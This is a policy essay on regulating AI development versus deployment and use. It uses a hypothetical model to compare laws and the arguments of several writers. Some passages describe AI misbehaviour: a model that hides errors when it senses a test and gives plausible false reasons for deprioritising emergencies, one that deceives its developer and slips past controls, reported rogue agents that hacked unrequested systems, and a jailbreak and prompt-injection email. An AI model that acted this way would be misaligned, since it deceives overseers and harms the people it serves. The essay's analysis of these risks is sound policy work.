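# Regulating AI Development or Deployment When Future Capabilities Are Uncertain

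## Where the law can intervene, and what regulators do not know

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation governs how companies build and release AI systems and what people may do with them. Most of it is only a few years old. The European Union adopted the first comprehensive statute, the AI Act, in 2024. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The bills cover subjects as different as fake campaign videos, biased hiring software and models that might help someone build a weapon.

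Lawmakers can regulate the building of a model, its release, a particular use of it, or the company behind it. The choice is difficult because nobody knows what the next models will be able to do, and a statute usually stays in force after the models its drafters had in mind are obsolete. People also use the terms loosely, so someone who wants to "regulate deployment, not development" may support or oppose mandatory tests before a model launches. Following a single model from its first training run to its everyday use makes the options easier to tell apart.

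### The life of one model

Alder is a hypothetical model from a hypothetical Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue. It starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights". In pretraining, the company feeds it an enormous quantity of text and keeps adjusting the weights so that Alder gets better at predicting what comes next. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Alder takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, more than 66 times as many as GPT-3, according to *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (2024) by Alexander Macgillivray, a former Biden administration official. The same paper puts the cost of building a modern model from scratch at more than $100 million.

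The next stage is post-training, in which the company trains Alder further on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Staff can now run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Companies often keep a second, "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and their own researchers use it.

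The company then deploys Alder internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Its engineers let Alder write code, launch experiments and help design its successor. This is ordinary practice. The paper cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated roughly 90% of Anthropic's internal code. Internal deployment has no clear starting point, because a model can gradually change from an experiment into an indispensable tool without any announcement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most capable models, both refer to a developer using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

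A duty that applies up to this point is a development rule. Examples are a requirement to get a licence before starting a large training run and an obligation to protect the weights from theft.

The company can release Alder as a service or as open weights. If it offers a service, the weights stay on its own computers, and it can watch for abuse, narrow access or switch the model off. It can also widen access in stages, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their cyber defences before the model became more widely available (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Governments can also have a hosted model switched off. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier (most capable) models under an export-control order.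 If the company instead publishes Alder's weights for anyone to download, neither it nor a government can recall the copies or switch them off, so release is the last moment at which a duty on the developer can affect all of them.

After release, other firms build on the model. A software company connects Alder to a recruitment product, adds its own instructions and filters, and gives it a database of applicants. An employer in Lyon buys the product and sorts 4,000 CVs with it. At this stage, the law can impose duties based on what the software does, whichever model it runs on. Such a duty is called a use rule. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV sorting as a "high-risk" use under the EU's Act, alongside credit scoring and exam marking.

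The context of a harm also becomes visible when a model is used. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a model that can discuss virology in detail might speed up vaccine research or help someone make a bioweapon, depending on who is asking and why. A regulator who looks only at Alder's training run doesn't have that information. The employer in Lyon has plenty of it, but may lack both the skill and the motive to act on it.

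The law can also intervene earlier in the supply chain than Alder. Curl and Rozenshtein's map of the industry starts with chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers, continues to model developers, and ends with deployers, platforms and end users. An entity-based rule instead applies to a company because of its characteristics, such as its revenue or research budget.

### Two meanings of "deployment", and a border case

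Regulating deployment can mean regulating a model's release or its use. A release rule binds Alder's developer when it makes the model available. A use rule binds the recruitment firm or the employer, possibly years later, and may never apply to the developer.

A requirement to test a model before release is a release rule, because it applies only if the company wants to launch the model. If Alder stays in-house for good, the company never has to run the test, so a release rule can leave internal deployment untouched. The requirement still feels like regulation of development to the company, because the developer does the testing on a model that no outsider has used, and a bad result may send the engineers back to training.

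The burden of a pre-release check depends on how long it delays release, since a finished product earns nothing until it is released. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

### What sets a rule off, and what it then requires

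A law's trigger is the fact that makes it apply, and its duty is what somebody must then do. People tend to describe a law by only one of the two, which causes much confusion because the trigger and the duty can come at opposite ends of a model's lifecycle.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its duties apply only if the company also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Alder's developer therefore falls under the law during pretraining. The best-known duty applies much later. According to METR, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the time it releases a new model. In the meantime, it must send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes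 "catastrophic risk" as covering a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model, so the theft of stored weights could count.

Release triggers the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they fall on companies that place such a model on the European market. But for the models with the greatest potential for harm, the duties to assess risk and maintain security cover the whole life of the model, which the Commission dates from the first large pretraining run, according to the law firm Freshfields. Because a company cannot secure a training run after it has ended, anyone who expects to sell such a model in Europe has to act during training as if the law already applied.

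Since 2 December 2026, a newer EU rule has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, the ban applies to providers if such output is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and reasonable safeguards are missing. The ban depends on what users will be able to make, so in practice providers must build in safeguards beforehand.

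Rules also differ in whether they apply before harm (ex ante), as licences and compulsory tests do, or after it (ex post). The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act is an ex post rule, since it obliges platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images when someone notifies them. Liability in court is partly both, because it compensates victims and also deters companies from carelessness. An ex ante rule can apply after development has finished. For example, the EU's high-risk rules oblige the recruitment firm to prepare before it sells its product, long after Alder's training ended. Ex post duties can also arise before any release. If Alder deceived its developer and slipped past the company's controls in the lab, SB 53 would require an incident report within 15 days.

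Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that developers are the first to bear the cost of ex ante rules, which they usually pass on to customers, while victims are the first to bear the cost of ex post rules and then have to seek compensation. Ex ante rules also require lawmakers to predict the harm, and the harms of general-purpose models are hard to predict.

### Known odds and unknown odds

A motor insurer cannot say which drivers will crash this year but has a good idea how many will. Economists call this risk, meaning that the possible outcomes and their odds are known. When nobody has sound odds, they call it uncertainty, a usage that goes back to Frank Knight in the 1920s.

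The difference matters because the standard test for a precaution needs a probability. If p is the chance of a harm, H its size and C the cost of the precaution, the precaution pays when

p × H > C

Suppose a month's delay for testing would cost Alder's developer $40 million and would reliably prevent a $1 billion disaster. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of that disaster is above 4%. If seventy of a thousand comparable releases had led to such disasters, a regulator could estimate the chance at 7% and justify ordering the delay. No such record exists for Alder. One expert puts the chance at 0.1%, which makes the expected loss $1 million, and another puts it at 10%, which makes it $100 million. The delay is worth its cost only on the second estimate.

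Some decision theorists would say that a careful official can always settle on a best estimate and act on it. That is reasonable advice for a single decision, but it is less helpful for a statute, which sets one rule for many models that do not exist yet and may have to deal with a harm nobody foresaw.

Some facts about AI can be known without this uncertainty. The recruitment firm can run its product on 10,000 old applications and count the mistakes for men and for women. People will still disagree over whether the result is fair, since researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, but they will be disagreeing about values rather than error rates. Uncertainty is greatest for new general-purpose models and decreases as a product's use narrows to one job.

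### Four separate unknowns

There are at least four kinds of uncertainty about what future models will do, and a law can handle one but fail on another.

The first unknown is how capable future AI will be, which is in some ways the least mysterious. Macgillivray observed that for more than a decade, more computation and more data had produced more capable models. That trend is a rough guide to the direction of progress, but not to how far it will continue. He also described the history of AI as one of reaching the limits of an approach and then looking for another.

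A forecaster may correctly predict that Alder's successors will carry out long cyberattacks unaided, but be wrong by three years about when. The dates when laws take effect can also change. The EU has postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI now writes much of the code for new AI products, and Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, argues that this gives policymakers less time to react.

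Regulators also do not know which skills will improve. Macgillivray gives the example of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Language models did no better than chance until, at some point, they became much better, and nobody had a way to predict when. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the sudden improvement in mathematics that came with OpenAI's o1, in a field where critics had found earlier models especially weak. This uncertainty weakens any law that names its dangers in advance. The US government's voluntary review scheme has this problem. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, officials use a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models to cover. A model that was unexpectedly good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

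Finally, nobody can be sure where new ability will come from. It can come from bigger training runs or from more inference compute, the computation used to run a model. The o1 model improved partly by working through a problem at length before answering. New ability can also come from the software around a model. Sexton points out that agent products such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, which let a model operate a computer, are not themselves frontier models, and that rules written for models will not cover them. Imitation can also be cheap. Vicuna's developers trained a basic public model on conversations with a leading system and claimed to come close to the leaders for $300. A new architecture, or basic design, might break the link between computation and ability altogether.

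Kwon and Casper report that the EU's Code calls for a new evaluation when a model gains inference compute or new tools, although the developer largely judges whether the change is big enough to matter.

Anyone who decides what triggers a rule has to guess about some of these unknowns. A trigger based on training computation relies on a guess about where ability comes from, and a list of uses relies on a guess about where harm will appear. The table lists six current rules, what triggers each one, and the stage at which the trigger and the duty apply.

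| Rule | Trigger | Stage of trigger | Stage of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market | Release | Pretraining onward, for the riskiest models |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, revenue above $500 million | Pretraining | Internal deployment and release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Before release | Before release; voluntary |
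| EU ban on intimate-image and child-abuse generators | Purpose or foreseeable output | Expected use | Post-training and integration |
| EU high-risk rules (stand-alone systems from December 2027) | A listed use, such as CV sorting | Use | Integration and use |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Notice of a non-consensual intimate image | Use | After the harm |

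## The case for regulating development

Of the six rules in the table, only California's SB 53 starts to apply while a company is still training its model. People who favour development rules think the others start too late. They argue that by the time a model goes on sale, its developer has already made most of the choices that determine how dangerous it is, and copies may be beyond anyone's control.

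*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out this argument at length. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, though not all endorsed every claim. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of their proposals apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

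When "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" was published in 2023, many AI laws and bills dealt with particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. The paper describes these rules as useful but likely to miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and abilities spread quickly.

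### Why release may be too late

A model can gain a skill suddenly, as happened with three-digit arithmetic, although Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate these jumps. A general-purpose model can also attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all. People keep finding new abilities after release. Users discovered that a model solves problems better when they ask it to reason step by step, and customers can fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data.

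A law aimed at hospitals and power stations covers users its drafters could identify. If Alder unexpectedly proved able to help a beginner make a nerve agent, the dangerous users would be people no sector regulator supervises. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want intensive testing before wide release, while the developer can still hold the model back.

Misuse is hard to stop because nobody can specify exactly how a model should behave in every situation and then guarantee that it will. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. Attackers can also hide commands in ordinary text. For example, a harmless-looking email may contain an instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to forward private data. Safeguards also have to cover abilities that the developer hasn't discovered yet. These problems are a good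 reason to build in protections before release, but a weaker reason to regulate training, because a company can keep fixing a hosted model for as long as it runs the service.

AI capabilities spread quickly, which is a reason to regulate development as well as deployment. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Other developers can also reproduce a model's capabilities without its weights. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it, and a group of researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in two years.

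A thief who copied Alder's helpful-only version before release would get all of its abilities without its refusals. David Janků makes a related point in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations. A laboratory may accidentally build a dangerous model, discover the danger in its own tests and decide not to release it, but someone may still steal the model or deploy it by mistake. Janků wants governments to act before development begins, by defining which systems are too risky to build and requiring safety guarantees.

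### Who is able to act

Advocates also claim that developers understand their models better than anyone further down the supply chain. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, makes this case to the British government, which leaves AI to the regulators of each sector. For example, if the government wants AI products to resist jailbreaks, it can make one request to a handful of frontier companies that have the expertise, instead of thousands of requests to intermediaries that lack it. Ritchie compares this to road safety, where some rules govern how people drive and others require manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

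Ritchie adds that only developers can fix certain harms, such as a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children or a model that escapes human control. The employer in Lyon shows why this is plausible. It can stop using its recruitment software, but it cannot retrain Alder and may not know when the underlying model has changed.

Developers' advantage has limits, though. Anderljung and colleagues concede that a developer cannot see the context in which people will use its model. Users have also repeatedly found abilities and faults that developers missed in their own models. The argument from expertise is therefore strong for a model's general behaviour and weak for decisions about a particular applicant, patient or borrower. Ritchie accepts this and proposes rules for models in addition to rules for their use.

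### Dario Amodei's change of position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved from supporting disclosure to supporting government power over training in little more than a year. He is not a neutral witness, because such a law would apply to both Anthropic and its competitors. But he gives his reasons for each step in his essays.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had not asked for stricter rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 the company already expected that AI might help make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He cited the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to decide complicated trade-offs well, and the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too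 late to manage them easily. He feared that early legislation would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that the evidence they produced would help lawmakers write more precise rules later.

By June Amodei thought the evidence now existed, above all in the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. He now compared his proposal to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft in the United States. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published alongside the essay, gives the details. The proposal also included security for model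 weights, but the government's new power would apply at release. Amodei thought that later systems might be more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes and need harsher measures, but he advised against adopting such measures before the evidence supported them.

Three months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. But researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, so extra time had become useful.

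On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five elements that frontier AI legislation should have. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) report what each would involve:

1. Risk assessment requirements. A company would assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using the model internally, as well as when it sells it. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
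2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models. If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
3. Embedded evaluators. Independent experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee and check that its safety measures work as described.
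4. Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If it did not, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

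The clearest change since June is that the power to block would now cover a model that its developer never meant to sell. Amodei still rejects a general pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that companies can build it safely. Anthropic has meanwhile taken some voluntary steps, including postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

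### What a regulator must know

Development rules range from duties to disclose information to bans on building certain systems. Stricter rules generally require the regulator to know more about models that do not exist yet.

Disclosure rules are the least demanding form of regulation. Once the regulator knows which companies to question, those companies describe their models, tests and accidents. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to the financial reports that American law requires of listed companies, and recommend protection for whistleblowers. They also want regulators to guard the information, because a report on how a model could cause harm would also interest criminals. The weakness of these rules is that companies write their own accounts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate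 policy. He supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify them in a way that a determined company couldn't game.

A risk assessment before training can miss unexpected capabilities. When Alder's run begins, the engineers know how much computation they will use, what data they have collected and how the previous model performed. They can estimate Alder's general ability from this, but they might miss a sudden improvement in virology. Anderljung and colleagues described such assessments as a practice in its infancy. They also suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations, because tests of the old model reveal more about a successor that is only slightly stronger. Some of the assessment doesn't require forecasting what Alder will be good at. For example, an inspector can check whether a thief could copy the weights.

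Embedded evaluators watch development as it happens, so the regulator does not have to predict as much. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work among a bank's own staff. Evaluators would report incidents and check training methods as well as finished models. Their value depends on their access, and according to Mowshowitz, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access but have not fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also need someone with the power to act on their reports. Ritchie compares Britain's AI Security Institute to a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers, because it can warn ministers about a model but cannot compel its developer to do anything.

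A waiting period would be hard to administer because the regulator has to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one, and a company could stay below that line by improving its models in small steps. The regulator must also know how engineers are using the model inside the company, so the rule would be hard to enforce without evaluators there. If each new model helps build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most six models a year, even if training took no time. A 90-day wait would allow four, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial period would allow 26. None of these waits would limit how much each model improves on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told reporters that the proposed rules would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to the news site Common Dreams.

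Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a medicine, from a licence to develop one. They give several reasons for adding a development licence: thieves can steal a model before release, employees and contractors use models on a smaller scale long before the public does, and a company may never release a model but instead sell what the model invents. To get a development licence, a company might have to secure its weights, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new run.

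There are precedents for licensing research. American law requires special certification for experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. But an official licensing a pathogen laboratory has a list of known organisms, while one licensing Alder's training run cannot yet examine Alder. The official can assess whether the company is careful but can't establish that the model will be safe. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, when other methods appear inadequate. They also warned that hasty rules could become outdated, burden safety research and strengthen established companies, and that a regulator without enough experts could fall under the industry's influence.

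### Limits and bans

On the day Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and as humans become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

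Anderljung and colleagues worried about dangerous skills and the people who might exploit them, whereas OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible for people to control if it were far beyond their understanding. To apply a limit on this basis, a regulator would need a reliable way to measure how much smarter than people a system is before the system was finished. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will always involve some judgment.

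Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The penalties include up to 20 years in prison. Employees of several leading AI companies supported the bill, but it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

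The sponsors have given two descriptions of the technology they would ban. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. The press release *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, published in the Orlando Advocate, refers to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The difference in wording could decide whether the ban applies to existing models, since Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in one domain after another.

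A ban on development works best if companies can tell beforehand which training runs would break it. They often cannot, for the reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave. The bill partly allows for this by requiring the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds. Supervised destruction would eliminate a model on a company's own servers, but not a stolen copy.

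### Whether uncertainty strengthens the case

Uncertainty can favour some development rules, as the two experts' disagreement about Alder shows. One put the chance of a $1 billion disaster at 0.1% and the other at 10%. A regulator who found them equally credible would take the average, 5.05%, and expect a loss of $50.5 million. Ordering the month's delay would cost $40 million, so it would be narrowly worthwhile.

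Now suppose that evaluators inside the company could find out which expert was right, at a cost of $5 million. Half the time they would confirm the higher figure, and the regulator would order the delay. Half the time they would confirm the lower one, and the regulator would allow the release and accept an expected loss of $1 million. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of inspecting first is

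5 + (½ × 40) + (½ × 1) = 25.5

This is $14.5 million less than ordering a delay every time. Information is therefore valuable when experts disagree widely and an inspection can settle the disagreement, which supports disclosure and embedded evaluators.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, favor stricter rules and argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams. Case-by-case regulation would then fail, and companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. On this view, the $5 million spent on evaluators would be wasted, and the regulator would have to choose one policy for every model. In the Alder example, that policy would be to delay, and the argument for delay becomes much stronger if the possible disaster would cost more than $1 billion.

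The same ignorance also helps opponents of regulation. The 10% figure may be far too high, in which case a general delay would cost $40 million each time and prevent almost nothing. Amodei's earlier worry about rules that miss the real danger applies especially to laws that list particular threats or set a fixed limit on capability. Requirements to protect weights and report accidents have less of this problem, because they are useful whether Alder turns out to be dangerous in chemistry, hacking or a field nobody has considered.

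Mowshowitz thinks the November plan does too little. He agrees with much of it, including Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. But he considers the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". He notes that the main laboratories already test their models, so a testing requirement matters only if a bad result has consequences. Amodei's plan would let the government block a model, but Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to explain how testing and auditing would have real force. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts Anthropic's sincerity. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported was an industry draft that would have let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent.

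Mowshowitz's more basic objection is to Amodei's confidence that companies can build powerful AI safely, and to his promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei does not explain how the company would find out. Mowshowitz also asks him to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined it. The danger of authoritarian states getting ahead is a reason to reject a pause by the United States alone, but not a pause that China also observed. To oppose a joint pause, Amodei would have to rely on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

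## The case for regulating deployment and use

Amodei rejects a general pause because he worries about authoritarian rivals and lost benefits. Other writers think the same worries count against almost any compulsory limit on development. They would regulate what people do with models but leave companies free to train new ones.

Most of these writers want rules on how AI is used and doubt that rules on its release would work. One of them is Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubts that compulsory safety tests before release would work, because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses and the technology changes so fast. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that testers would have to anticipate every harmful task, setting and tool, including tools invented after the model was certified. It recommends continuous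 evaluation in the real world instead, much as governments regulate driving or the practice of medicine.

### Harm depends on what people do with a model

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, set out this view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, so it can't hurt anyone until somebody puts it to use, for example by connecting it to a hospital's records. He concludes that developing a model cannot be harmful. He also argues that a developer can't guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as a manufacturer can't make a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat.

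Fake product reviews show that harm can depend on how a model's output is used. A customer who wants help describing a kettle and a spammer who sells praise for kettles can type the same request and get the same paragraph. The fraud is posting the paragraph as a customer's honest opinion, which happens outside the model. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews accordingly does not target model developers.

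Howard also worries that making developers guarantee safety would concentrate power. A developer would keep the full model to itself and sell the public a restricted service, so people inside the company would have a far more powerful tool than anyone outside. Competitors and criminals would either steal the full model or pay to train their own. Howard would rather have open models, strict rules for high-risk applications and compulsory disclosure whenever someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Governments could also protect the infrastructure itself. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing all the printers would be hard, but easier than policing all the world's computers.

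Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a similar position in 2023, telling the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive and would help the largest companies capture their regulators, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Meta released its models openly, so it had a commercial interest in the same conclusion. LeCun also thought regulation was premature because models at the time could not plan or truly reason. Later developments have weakened that argument. By December 2026 frontier models were solving complicated problems by themselves and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

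LeCun still regards language models as a dead end. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 lecture in which he said that the next advance would come from world models, which predict what an action will do to the world. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build them. If he is right, laws designed around language models will target the wrong technology, while rules on the use of AI in hospitals will still apply. But LeCun also warned that it might be dangerous to let a system act when it can't predict the consequences, a defect for which its engineers, rather than its customers, would be responsible.

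Howard's claim that development is harmless depends on what counts as use. When Alder's developer lets the model write code and run experiments, the developer is already using the model, but a law on medicine, lending and hiring would not apply. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes hacks by rogue OpenAI agents, including one that targeted an Australian government website. Those agents were in use, but the hacks involved no patient, borrower or job applicant.

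### A use regime, step by step

Suppose a software firm builds a triage tool on Alder. It reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and decides who must see a doctor within the hour.

The firm deals with the existing health regulator, whose staff are already familiar with errors such as missed heart attacks. Older laws may apply too. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

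The regulator sets a standard for the task. The firm must test its tool on 5,000 old cases, including 200 real emergencies, and the tool must catch at least 196 of the emergencies. Once the tool is on sale, clinics must report every emergency it misses. In the first six months they see 200 emergencies and report three misses. Then Alder's developer updates the model, and the tool misses 14 of the next 200. The regulator orders clinics to stop using it until the firm can meet the standard again. Harmed patients can sue, and the firm's insurer may raise its premium.

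The regulator never had to forecast what Alder would be able to do or find out how much computation went into it. It didn't need to know that the developer had changed the model, because the reports showed the effect. The same standard would suit Alder's successor or a system with an entirely different design. Koonin, who is sceptical about regulating development, considers this kind of regulation feasible and notes that it is already under way in many fields.

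The triage tool is an easy case, though, because it has a regulator and an agreed measure of success, and missed emergencies come to light when the patients reach hospital. If a gang used Alder to write malware, there would be no standard for the task, and the gang would not report incidents.

### Faults that begin in training

Some faults come from the model rather than from any particular use of it. A witness made this point to Canadian parliamentarians, arguing that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT and that trying to address the most extreme risks one use at a time is bound to fail (openparliament.ca).

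Deception is the hardest problem for a regulator that oversees only use. Imagine that Alder's training rewarded it for answers that its graders liked, and that it learned to conceal mistakes when it could tell that someone was checking. The firm's 5,000 old cases look like a test, so Alder does well on them. In the clinics, it sends some emergencies to the back of the queue and gives plausible reasons for doing so. A doctor who reads one of these explanations has no reason to suspect the model. Employers using Alder to sort CVs might be seeing the same behaviour, but they report to a different regulator, if they report at all.

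Pooling the reports would help. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends a national database of AI incidents modelled on the one that pilots and airlines use. An analyst could then notice that a clinic, a bank and an employer had all had trouble with Alder in the same month. This would catch a fault that had already done some damage in many places, but not one that first appeared in a disaster.

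Deception is therefore a reason to examine the model itself, although it can make the developer's tests misleading too. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

### Harms that nobody can list

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most direct argument from uncertainty. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Howell argues that most AI regulation borrows its methods from risk management, and that these methods can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee.

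A companion post, AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), argues that to manage a harm, a regulator must be able to define it, detect it and design a remedy that prevents or reduces it. The remedy has to work without too many false alarms or missed cases, and it has to cost less than the harm. With generative models, the regulator can't get past defining the harm, because even developers don't know why a model produces a particular output, and customers can adapt it to purposes the developer never considered. At best, then, the regulator will manage harms that people have already encountered, such as biased output.

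In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell describes how a man once had to walk in front of motor cars with a flag. Lawmakers worried about speed because runaway horses had hurt people, although an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, and were unprepared when the flag disappeared. Howell argues that a rule based on the last technology can give people a false sense of security about the next one.

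She would usually wait for more information and have remedies ready in case something goes wrong. She thinks society should share the risk with developers because everyone benefits from AI. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes her proposal for an insurance fund, possibly international, to compensate victims of unexpected harms. She also sees some merit in letting independent outsiders evaluate models and their training data, which brings her closer to Anderljung and colleagues than the rest of her argument suggests.

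Howell's interviewer, James Pethokoukis, objected that a serious accident could provoke a severe backlash, so early safeguards might allow more innovation in the long run. Howell answered that this assumes people know what to guard against. Her answer is a good argument against rules that prohibit a list of specific dangers, but a much weaker one against a duty to secure a model's weights.

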